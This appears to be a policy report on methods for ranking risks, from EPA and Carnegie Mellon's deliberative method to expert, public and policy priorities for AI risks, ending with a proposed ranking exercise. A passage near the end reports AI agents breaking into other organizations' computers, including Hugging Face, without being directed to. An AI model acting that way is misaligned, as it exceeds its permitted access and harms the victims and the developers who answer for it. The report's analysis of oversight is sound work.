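*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) begins with the faults of earlier rankings. Their risk categories and descriptions varied widely, their materials made it hard to compare risks on everything that mattered, and nobody had tested whether the results were valid or whether another group would reproduce them.

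In the Carnegie Mellon method, experts first divide the risks into categories. The team wanted the categories to cover everything without overlapping, to fit the way managers organize their work, to be fair to the people affected, and to be few enough for participants to keep in mind. These aims can conflict, and the choice of categories affects the ranking. Suppose travel to school causes 12 serious injuries a year, three each among children who walk, cycle, ride in cars and take the bus, and playground falls cause five. Travel ranks first if it is one category, but playground falls rank first if travel is split into four, even though the injuries are the same.

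The experts then describe every risk on a standard summary sheet of a few pages. The sheet explains how the risk arises and what managers are already doing about it, and a table gives the same facts for each risk in the same order. To test the method, the team invented a middle school with 22 health and safety risks, including radon, bus accidents, food poisoning and lightning. The sheets for the school covered these attributes:

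| Type of information | What the sheet reported |
|---|---|
| Deaths | Expected number a year; chance for each student; most deaths likely in a single event |
| Illness and injury | Expected cases a year, divided by severity and by whether the effects last |
| Knowledge | How well scientists understand the risk; how uncertain the estimates are |
| Other qualities | Delay between exposure and harm; how far students and parents can control the exposure |

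Some of the rows reflect Slovic's studies. The most deaths in a single event is a measure of catastrophic potential, and the delay and the state of the science come from his "unknown" cluster. Participants can take these rows into account, or ignore everything but deaths if they think only deaths matter. But the experts still decide which rows to print, and the school's sheets had none for fairness or for trust in the people managing the risk.

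The ranking alternates between private and group judgement:

1. Each participant studies the sheets and ranks the risks alone, by overall concern.
2. Each participant says how important the different attributes are. The organizers use these weights to calculate a second ranking for that person.
3. The participant compares the two rankings and can revise the first.
4. Participants meet in small groups, discuss their reasons, and agree on a ranking.
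5. Each participant ranks the risks alone again.

The ranking calculated from a participant's weights can conflict with the one she gave directly. For example, she may say she cares mostly about deaths but rank a frightening, rarely fatal risk first. She then has to decide whether her ranking or her weights were wrong. The final private ranking is a check on group pressure, because anyone who only went along with the others can say so.

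### Do people agree when they use it?

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked the risks at the invented school. The direct and calculated rankings were reasonably consistent for both individuals and groups. Participants reported being very satisfied with how their groups made decisions and with the results, and statistical analysis of the rankings supported those reports.

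Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. If bus accidents cause more deaths, injuries and lasting harm than lightning, for example, they rank higher however people weight those attributes. Weights matter when one risk is worse in one respect and better in another.

For example, a group might score two risks from 0 to 10 on deaths in an ordinary year and on the size of the worst event. Risk C gets 2 for ordinary deaths and 10 for the worst event. Risk D gets 6 and 1. If the group gives ordinary deaths 60 percent of the weight, C scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 10) = 5.2 and D scores (0.6 × 6) + (0.4 × 1) = 4.0, so C ranks first. At 80 percent, C falls to 3.6 and D rises to 5.0, so D ranks first. The researchers found less agreement for a set of risks that varied more in this way, which suggests that the method works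 least well when the ranking depends most on people's values.

The experiment is good evidence that the method produces more stable rankings than an unstructured discussion probably would, but it can't show that the rankings are correct. The participants all read the same sheets, so if a sheet had overstated the danger from radon tenfold, they could have all agreed on a wrong ranking. They were also professionals, who are used to reading tables of risks.

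In 2004, Henry Willis and colleagues extended the method to environmental risks by adding ecological damage to the summary sheets. Participants could then weigh harm to people against harm to nature in a single ranking, which EPA's staff and its Science Advisory Board had declined to do.

Russell Lundberg applied the method to homeland security in his RAND dissertation, *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology*, which covered natural disasters, accidents and terrorist attacks. He and Willis described the approach, using members of the general public as participants, in *Deliberative Risk Ranking to Inform Homeland Security Strategic Planning*. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations*, they found that the method's rankings were better informed and less biased than those from a nationally representative survey. This supports the idea that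 ordinary people change their judgements when they have good information and time to think. However, the two exercises had different participants, which may explain some of the difference.

### What the method leaves undone

The Carnegie Mellon method comes closer to Russell's standard of a public that makes informed choices than anything EPA or the states tried. Participants can see what the experts know and how unsure they are, and everyone has to state how much each kind of harm matters. A reader of EPA's 1987 list, by contrast, couldn't undo the staff's decision to leave out consent and fairness.

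The method doesn't supply missing data. The researchers could fill in every box for the school because they had invented the school. For a problem as poorly studied as worker exposure to chemicals, an accurate summary sheet would have shown a range so wide that participants could defend almost any rank, though they would at least have known that they were guessing.

The experts also keep a lot of control, since they choose the categories and attributes before anyone else takes part. Organizers could reduce this by asking the people affected to help draft both, much as Vermont's committee did with its public survey. A few dozen participants also have no authority to decide for everyone else. They can show what some people think after studying the evidence, but voters who haven't studied it may still prefer their old priorities, and legislators answer to voters.

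James Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* (1997), described comparative risk as a method for allocating an agency's resources. A ranking by concern can't do this alone, because it leaves out the remedies. It also gives only the order of the risks, without their relative or absolute size. The risk ranked first could be almost equal to the second or a hundred times worse, and a budget officer would want to know which. According to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, staff at the Department of Homeland Security had to adapt the ranking method because they wanted to know which threats stood out from the rest.

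## Do AI safety priorities match the risks that experts rank highest?

AI safety priorities partly match the risks that experts rank highest. Experts rank weapons, cyberattacks and other dangerous AI capabilities near the top, and leading developers and governments concentrate on these too. Experts also worry that AI will concentrate power in a few companies or governments, but AI laws and policy documents rarely cover this risk. This suggests a gap like EPA's for at least one major risk. The evidence doesn't show how large the gap is, because the studies that rank AI risks don't measure how much money or how many people are devoted to each one.

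### Who sets the priorities

No agency has a role in AI like EPA's in pollution, so developers, governments and funders each choose what to work on.

The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) publish safety frameworks that name the dangers they test for. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracked three: cyberattacks, AI that speeds up its own improvement, and help with biological and chemical weapons. An earlier version included persuasion, which the company moved to other policies. OpenAI tracked a danger only if it was plausible, severe, new, measurable, and either sudden or impossible to undo.

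The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, has a similar list. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that year and said the institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias. Other rules cover more ordinary harms. The EU's AI Act, for example, regulates AI used in hiring and lending, where discrimination is a major worry.

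Private funders tend to sort their work differently. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, which it divided mostly by technical problem. A grant for research on how to see what is happening inside a model doesn't belong to any one risk, because better methods might reduce several risks at once.

### Lists that don't rank anything

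The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database that sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. It does not show which risks are larger. Neil Thompson, one of the project's leaders, told MIT CSAIL that the team was starting with a checklist and would use it to notice when everyone concentrated on one risk and overlooked others of similar importance.

Counts from this kind of database show what people write about, not how they rank the risks. FM Magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported that 76 percent of the frameworks covered failures and limitations of AI systems, while 71 percent covered discrimination and toxic content. A risk can appear in most frameworks because it is familiar, or because people copied it from one framework to the next.

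The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, is also an inventory. It reviews the evidence on threats ranging from biased algorithms to loss of control but doesn't rank them by size.

### What 272 experts thought

The main ranking comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked on AI risk for at least two years or published on it, and 214 completed all three rounds.

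For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments added no new AI-specific protections. In the other, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

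| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

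"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" are skills such as deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing to release unsafe systems. "False information" means an AI system's unintended errors. Deliberate propaganda is a separate category.

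The order within the top five means very little, because the averages differ by only 0.05 of a point and the intervals overlap.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warned against combining these estimates as if the risks were separate and independent, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several. Combined that way, at exactly 10 percent each, the 18 risks would give a 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent, chance of at least one catastrophe.

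The researchers also counted events far short of the end of civilization as catastrophes, including more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. American regulators usually value preventing a death at about $10 million or more, so by their standard $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths at most. Two risks could therefore get the same score even though one was a hundred times worse. The researchers acknowledged that their thresholds might not be equivalent. They had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks may already cost more than that each year.

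### How much weight the ranking can bear

The experts' percentages are probably less reliable than their broad ranking of the risks. Saeri and colleagues noted that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. If the experts exaggerated every risk by the same proportion, the ranking would not change.

A bigger problem is that different people rated different risks. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Someone who chose to spend years on a problem probably thinks it is serious, and specialists in one field may be gloomier than those in another. EPA's non-cancer group had a related problem in 1987, when its members often had to rely on whichever colleague ran the relevant program.

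The sample wasn't random either. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20 percent) took part. The other participants came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company and 12 for a government, so the people who set most of the priorities had little influence on the ranking.

On one question in the study, every respondent considered all 24 risks and picked the three they were most concerned would cause harm in the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8 percent of respondents, followed by power centralization (23.5), large-scale disinformation (22.1), and a tie between dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 each). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so even the top choice was picked only about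 twice as often as expected by chance.

Experts ranked the risks fairly differently by severity than by concern. Competitive dynamics tied for first on severity but was not among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth for concern. Only weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralization made the top five on both, so they are the safest to treat as risks that experts consider large.

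The Science Advisory Board's complaint about EPA's 1987 list applies here too. Competitive dynamics is a cause of harm, while false information is closer to a harm itself. If a company in a race releases a model too early and someone uses it to build a weapon that kills people, the deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons. It isn't clear how to compare competitive dynamics with the other two.

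The experts gave a low rating to harm to AI systems themselves, a risk listed in case some are sentient. This rating was also close to meaningless, because the severity scale only described harm to people, property and the environment. The researchers left this risk out of their figures and warned readers not to conclude that the experts thought it unimportant.

### Ranking what to do about the risks

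The Delphi study didn't estimate the cost of reducing each risk, so it can't show where the next dollar would do the most good. Across its two scenarios, pragmatic efforts cut the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, from 16.6 to 7 percent, but cut the chance from power centralization by only about two fifths, from 18 to 11 percent. This might mean that competitive dynamics are easier to fix. But the researchers didn't specify the efforts, so each expert may have imagined different policies with different costs.

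The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) came closer to asking about marginal risk reduction. For its *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 specialists rated 105 areas of technical research on importance and tractability, and IAPS multiplied the two scores to measure each area's "promise". A hypothetical area that scored 5 for importance and 2 for tractability would get 10, less than the 12 for an area that scored 3 and 4. IAPS defined the scores in terms of how much severe harm $10 million of funding could prevent.

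According to *Expert Survey*, the most promising areas included tests of whether models can help with CBRN weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people, as well as ways to oversee AI agents and research on how new abilities emerge as models grow. Leading developers already run the CBRN and cyberattack tests. Promise is the measure closest to the value of an extra dollar, and by that measure the experts largely supported what developers were doing.

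This evidence is thin for any single area. According to IAPS's *Expert Survey* page, each expert rated only part of the list. If each had rated 20 areas, the average area would have had about ten ratings. IAPS also acknowledged that its method worked against research unlikely to produce usable results within two years. Shifrin described the same problem at EPA, where a program could need years of funding before it achieved anything.

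For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how well various protective measures would work. In *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the security company Irregular made separate lists of the most important and the most cost-effective priorities in AI security, and the two did not fully match. Irregular rated basic tools, such as shared testing methods and incident response plans, as the most cost-effective, while the priorities it rated most important usually required governments or several organizations to act together.

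### What the public worries about

The best comparison of experts and the public comes from the Pew Research Center. In 2024 it put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts, and it published the results in April 2025. These are the shares who said they were extremely or very concerned about three of the possible harms:

| Possible harm | Public | Experts |
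|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| AI leading to job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public mostly agreed on inaccurate information and bias, but the public was more than twice as likely to be very worried about jobs.

Pew found its experts through AI conferences, and most were optimistic about the technology, whereas the Delphi participants in the MIT study specialized in AI's risks. Even assuming pragmatic efforts, the Delphi participants gave inequality and unemployment an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The questions were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. But anyone who argues that priorities should follow expert opinion has to specify which experts they mean.

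A second Pew survey, published in September 2025, asked Americans who saw a high risk to society from AI to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from 27 percent, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. The closest category in the Delphi study is overreliance, which ranked 20th for severity. The severity scale did not include harms such as losing the ability to write or make friends, so the public and the experts may differ in what they count as harm, as they often did with EPA's rankings.

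Neither Pew survey asked about most of the 24 risks, including power centralization.

### Measuring effort by risk

The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model read about 1,000 law and policy documents and rate how well each one covered the same 24 risks. The documents came from the March 23, 2026 version of a collection at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

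The most covered risks included security weaknesses in AI systems, unreliable performance, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five least covered were harm to AI systems, risks from many AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and creativity, centralization of power, and environmental harm.

These results are rough. Most of the documents were American and federal, and many were only proposals. A minor bill counted as much as a major law. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the team chose its language model by comparing five models with human reviewers on just six documents. "Governance failure" also came near the top, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* says to ignore this result because the model had misunderstood the category.

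MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced that the Delphi team would next check whether organizations were responding in proportion to the experts' concern. To do this, Thompson explained in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, the team had collected 13,000 public documents, such as annual reports, and recorded which of the 24 risks each company responded to.

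*Unmitigated?* (2026) reviewed the world's largest companies and found little relationship between the AI risks they acknowledged and those that experts had ranked highest. The companies mostly mentioned discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud. Among the largest 100, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risks.

Data on research is harder to match with the risks. In a 2024 report for IAPS, Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by technical approach. They found little or nothing on the safety of many AI systems interacting, a risk that also gets little coverage in policy documents. But most approaches don't correspond to a single risk, so a count of papers can't show how much research the other risks on the list receive.

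The makeup of the Delphi panel is a poor measure of how many people work on each risk. The panel included 125 people with expertise in AI systems pursuing the wrong goals and 80 with expertise in power centralization, but panelists could claim as many fields as they liked, and they weren't a random sample of everyone who works on AI risk.

### Putting the three together

In this table, "middle" means a risk ranked in neither the top five nor the bottom five for coverage in policy documents. The data on public concern come from Pew's questions, which only roughly match the MIT categories.

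| Risk | Expert severity (of 24) | Expert concern (of 24) | Public very concerned | Policy documents | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 1st (tied) | 4th (tied) | Unknown | Middle | Rarely mention it |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 1st (tied) | 1st | Unknown | Middle | Often mention it |
| Competitive dynamics | 1st (tied) | 6th or lower | Unknown | Middle | Rarely mention it |
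| Power centralization | 4th | 2nd | Unknown | Bottom five | Rarely mention it |
| False information | 5th | 6th or lower | 66% | Middle | Unknown |
| Inequality and unemployment | 6th or lower | 6th or lower | 56% | Middle | Unknown |
| Discrimination | 6th or lower | 6th or lower | 55% | Middle | Often mention it |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | 6th or lower | 6th or lower | Unknown | Middle | Rarely mention it |
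| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 6th or lower | 6th or lower | Unknown | Top five | Unknown |
| Environmental harm | 6th or lower | 6th or lower | Unknown | Bottom five | Unknown |

The amounts of money and staff devoted to each AI risk are unknown. Morgenstern's comparison at EPA gave no budget figures either, but it at least rested on the judgement of someone who had seen the whole agency's spending.

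The mismatch in what companies say is only weak evidence that they neglect risks. A supermarket chain has good reason to write about discrimination in hiring and not about biological weapons. *Unmitigated?* partly accounts for this by considering how exposed each kind of business is. When the experts had judged a company "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, the company failed to acknowledge it 77 percent of the time. That is harder to excuse, although a bank could be working on a risk that it would rather not discuss in public.

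The review also contains little information about the organizations that matter most. Companies that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged more risks than others did, but Thompson still listed frontier developers and governments as groups his team hoped to cover in future.

Power centralization is the risk that laws and policies are most likely to be neglecting. Experts placed it near the top on both questions, yet few of the documents covered it. But much of EPA's apparent neglect in 1987 involved problems that were mainly another agency's responsibility, and something similar could be happening here. Antitrust law applies to AI companies whether or not it mentions AI, and the Georgetown collection might not include it. Saeri and colleagues wrote that competition policy and labor protections were better suited to these problems than developers' safety teams. Still, the experts were also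 worried about political power, which antitrust law wasn't designed to control.

Weapons and cyberattacks show less sign of a mismatch. Experts ranked them high, developers track them, the EU code covers them, and companies acknowledge them. Showing that they get too large a share of resources would require figures on money and staff, which are missing.

The table also doesn't show AI safety effort following public opinion, the way EPA's effort seemed to. More than half of Americans were very worried about losing jobs to AI, but the developers' frameworks and the EU code focus on other risks.

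### Why attention goes where it does

If effort doesn't follow the experts' ranking, it may follow what people can measure. OpenAI made measurability an explicit condition for tracking a danger. A developer can test whether a model answers questions about viruses or breaks into a practice network, but there is no similar test for whether it will concentrate power. Measurability may explain much of what developers prioritize, but it explains governments' priorities less well. The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* points out that job losses are measurable and still get little attention in AI policy. Its author thinks governments favor problems that existing institutions can handle. Preventing job losses would require labor ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together, whereas AI companies already work on making models follow instructions.

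Recent incidents could also affect which risks get priority. Thompson's examples of harm from AI included discrimination by a recruitment tool, fraud, and weapons and cyberattacks, the three risks that large companies mention most. But he may have picked them because they were familiar, and he noted that most incidents go unreported. Incidents also can't explain why developers work so hard to prevent biological attacks, since there is no publicly known case of AI enabling a mass-casualty one.

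Commercial interest is another likely influence. Customers will leave a company whose model is unreliable or leaks their data, so developers would work on these problems even if they cared only about profit. By contrast, Saeri and colleagues argued that a developer who slows down to avoid a race bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit. A company that acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk would also have to criticize its own behavior. The companies the experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it, which fits this explanation.

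The law probably explains the priorities of ordinary companies better than those of frontier developers. Discrimination and privacy laws existed long before chatbots, and companies that break them can be taken to court. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of what American companies tell investors, cites earlier findings that companies often played down climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators forced them to disclose more. Several frontier developers, by contrast, published safety frameworks before any law required one.

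Some of these explanations justify the mismatch better than others. If a danger gets more attention because researchers can measure it, work on it may also be more likely to succeed, so it could deserve the money even if another danger is larger. Fear of lawsuits is a good reason for a company's lawyers to worry about discrimination first, but it doesn't help a government or a charity decide which risk to work on next.

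## Could a ranking exercise discipline AI safety priorities?

A ranking of risks disciplines priorities if it makes someone with authority shift effort to match it or explain publicly why they won't. EPA's rankings seldom did this because nobody was required to respond to them. A ranking of AI risks would probably have as little effect unless the people who control budgets or product releases agreed in advance to respond to it.

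Even with that backing, a ranking couldn't settle whether a very unlikely catastrophe deserves more effort than a common harm, because experts' estimates of the catastrophe's probability vary enough to put it first or last. A ranking would be more useful for showing that hardly anyone is working on a risk most experts rate high.

Requiring developers to explain why they left out a risk would already change what some of them do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 10 percent for how well it justified leaving out risks. The developer had published conditions for including a risk, much like OpenAI's, but didn't say which condition persuasion or loss of control had failed to meet. One sentence about each risk would have let outsiders check its reasoning.

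### A possible design

No organization appears to have run all of the following exercise for AI. Its design is inferred from EPA's record, the Carnegie Mellon experiments and the gaps in the 2025 Delphi study, and nobody has tested it.

1. The bodies that will use the ranking promise to publish a response within a fixed time, such as 90 days.
2. The organizers write about 20 scenarios, such as "criminals use a public AI model to shut down several hospitals", and assign each possible event to only one of them.
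3. They keep three kinds of harm on separate lists: death and illness, financial loss, and damage to rights and democratic institutions.
4. Analysts estimate each risk with the safeguards in place on a given date. They also estimate how much harm those safeguards prevent.
5. They put the evidence for every scenario on a short sheet with standard headings, including the range of estimates and the reasons for disagreement.
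6. A panel studies the sheets, and its members rank the scenarios privately, discuss them, and rank them again.
7. A second panel ranks possible interventions by how much harm the next $10 million would prevent across all the scenarios.
8. The organizers publish both rankings, the dissenting views, and the date of the next round.

The scenarios should be narrower than the Delphi study's categories. Its "Weapons and cyberattacks" category included both a government's autonomous weapons program and one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. Saeri and colleagues kept the categories broad to limit the experts' workload. They also asked how vulnerable 14 industries were to each risk, so an expert in all 24 risks would have had to give 336 industry ratings. An exercise meant only to set priorities could drop those questions and spend the time on narrower scenarios.

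Separate lists would also avoid the problem of the study's single scale for ten kinds of harm. The scale put permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as more than a million deaths, although the researchers acknowledged that its severity might be closer to that of 100 million deaths. With separate lists, whoever sets the budget would have to compare these harms openly.

The estimate of prevented harm matters because safeguards cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A company under commercial pressure might want to drop the monitoring, and dropping it would look safer than it was if the sheet gave only the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

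*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors keep a dated log of every scenario and the reasons for each estimate. Someone repeating a ranking exercise could use such a log to see whether a rank changed because of new evidence or because different people took part.

The panel could divide the work by skill. Specialists would write the sheets, forecasters with good track records would estimate the probabilities, and members of the public would help decide how much each harm matters. Everyone would rank every scenario, whereas most of the Delphi ratings came only from specialists in the risk being rated.

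Ranking interventions is the part of the exercise most worth funding. Saeri and colleagues proposed a separate Delphi study of how effective and practical possible measures are. But they also cited an international standard, ISO 31000, as advising organizations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. A panel that followed this advice literally would ignore what each measure costs. EPA's Science Advisory Board had already said in 1990 that spending needn't be proportional to risk.

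### Where the comparison with EPA breaks down

EPA's staff started with broad categories, little data and a lot of judgement, and an AI panel would too. The categories may be the easiest part to agree on. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared American, European and British documents and found that they listed similar harms under different names.

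Lack of data is a larger problem for AI. EPA's radon estimate started with miners who had developed lung cancer. Analysts can similarly start with past cases of AI-related cybercrime or fraud, but they have no past cases of humanity losing control of an AI system. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and that the lack of historical rates made estimates especially hard for AI pursuing the wrong goals, dangerous capabilities and power centralization.

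This is a difference of degree, since EPA's ecologists had no record of a warmer world either and judged warming by the extent and permanence of the damage. An AI panel could likewise rank the event by how bad it could be, but it could say little about how likely it is.

AI risks also overlap more than EPA's did. FAS and FLI's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for American policymakers, describes AI as worsening cyberattacks, manipulation of information and the spread of weapons all at once, so one failure could appear in several categories. Suppose three categories each have 30,000 expected deaths, including the same 20,000 from a scenario in which thieves steal a powerful model. An official who adds the categories gets 90,000 deaths, but the correct total is 20,000 + (3 × 10,000) = 50,000. The official would also credit a safeguard against theft with preventing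 60,000 deaths instead of 20,000.

Assigning each event to one scenario prevents double counting but can hide how one failure leads to another. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* partly addresses this by having assessors trace how each risk could spread or grow and write new scenarios for what they find. The list would get longer, so the organizers would have to decide which links mattered enough to include.

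Experts who work for AI companies pose another difficulty. EPA's managers had an interest in how their own programs ranked, and employees of an AI company may also own shares in it. But they know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. The Delphi panel included very few of them, which limited the conflict of interest but left the panel with little inside knowledge. A reasonable compromise is to let company employees supply evidence and answer questions but not vote.

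The lack of a common budget for AI safety is probably the most serious difference. EPA's Administrator could at least propose moving money from waste sites to radon, but nobody can propose moving it from one company's cyber team to another country's antitrust office.

### A catastrophe that ranks first or last

Saeri and colleagues cited forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The tournaments' threshold for a catastrophe was around 800 million deaths, much higher than the Delphi study's.

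For an invented comparison, suppose three familiar AI harms kill 20,000, 60,000 and 200,000 people a year. Over five years, they cause 100,000, 300,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. The catastrophe's expected toll is its probability times 800 million:

| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected deaths | Rank among the four risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 4th |
| 0.02% | 160,000 | 3rd |
| 0.05% | 400,000 | 2nd |
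| 0.35% | 2,800,000 | 1st |

The catastrophe ranks first once its probability reaches 0.125 percent, which is well inside the range of the forecasters' estimates. More discussion might narrow that range, but there is no record of past events to check the forecasts against.

How a risk is scored can matter as much as its probability. If this risk has a 0.35 percent chance of catastrophe (5 points on the Delphi study's scale) and otherwise causes negligible harm (1 point), its average severity is (0.0035 × 5) + (0.9965 × 1) = 1.014. It would rank close to the bottom even at the highest probability. A million deaths and 800 million deaths both get 5 points, so the score leaves out most of what makes this risk important.

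An uncertain rank doesn't always prevent a clear decision. Suppose $10 million of research would cut the catastrophe's probability by one hundredth of its current value. That prevents 800 expected deaths at the low estimate and 28,000 at the high one. If the best use of the same money on the familiar harms prevents 500 deaths, the research is better at either estimate. But if the research works only a tenth as well, it prevents between 80 and 2,800 deaths, and the choice depends on the probability. The effect of safety research is also a guess, so ranking interventions will sometimes settle the argument and sometimes shift it from the catastrophe's probability to the research's effectiveness.

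### How quickly a ranking would age

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the next level, "Critical". With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

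The two announcements were about seven months apart, and EPA's staff took nine months to produce their first ranking. An AI panel that started in January 2026 and worked at that speed would have finished after both announcements, and its evidence sheets would have described weaker models.

The Delphi study came out in June 2026, seven months after its last round. Since that round, AI agents have broken into other organizations' computers without anyone directing them to. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* mentions a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and other breaches by four versions of Anthropic's Claude. These incidents might not change the rank of weapons and cyberattacks, which was already at the top. They could raise the rank of AI pursuing the wrong goals, which was lower, because the agents did things their developers hadn't intended.

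The standards changed too. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that defined "High" and "Critical", so a panel using those words would have had to record which version it meant. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and introducing safety reviews at each stage of development. The public's risk from such a model depends on a company decision that could change suddenly.

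But a more capable model doesn't always increase risk, because the developer may also restrict access or improve safeguards. Other risks, such as biased hiring software, probably change more slowly. A full ranking once a year may therefore be enough, if the organizers also update individual evidence sheets after a serious incident, a new capability or the loss of a safeguard.

### Who could own the exercise?

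The owner of a ranking exercise would need good evidence, independence from developers, and enough authority to get a response. None of the obvious candidates has all three.

| Possible owner | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests major American models before release | Can't compel developers or other departments to act |
| EU AI Office | Has legal powers over general-purpose AI developers | Doesn't control research funding or most policy on jobs and competition |
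| Auditors under the White House accord | Could see companies' internal controls | May check only the risks the accord names |
| Company board committees | Can make management respond | Owe their duties to the company, not the public |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal agencies | Congress controls their budgets |

The UK institute may have the best access to evidence. When a member of Parliament asked how departments coordinated their preparations for loss of control, the AI minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), cited the institute's research. But GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that evaluations tend to lag behind deployment. Because the institute focuses on security, it might also leave jobs and discrimination off the list of risks before anyone had compared them with the others.

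It also lacks power. According to ITPro, the government promised new AI protections in autumn 2026, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, objected that the plan created no new regulatory powers and imposed no obligations on developers.

The EU AI Office is in a stronger position. It supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can ask developers for documents, and its parent body, the European Commission, can fine them. The Office could ask every developer to complete the same ranking. However, the EU's code of practice already tells developers which four risks they must assess, so the Office would have to be willing to reconsider that list.

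President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't say what auditors must test. It names cyber, biological and chemical threats, as well as models that unexpectedly hack into systems. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work for all these risks without asking whether the company had overlooked a worse one.

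Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a giant loophole in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Her company sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules for choosing auditors, but the question is fair when companies hire their own auditors.

The board committees are more promising than the auditors because they can demand an answer from the managers who control spending. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies would aim to have these committees meet by January 31, 2027. A committee could ask management to respond to an outside ranking as part of its review, though the accord doesn't require this.

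The US government's next opportunity is a report due by about February 1, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a new Super Intelligence Force, announced on October 4, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. A list of risks alone would give agencies little reason to change their budgets, but if the report identifies the risks that get too little effort, the force could ask each agency for a response.

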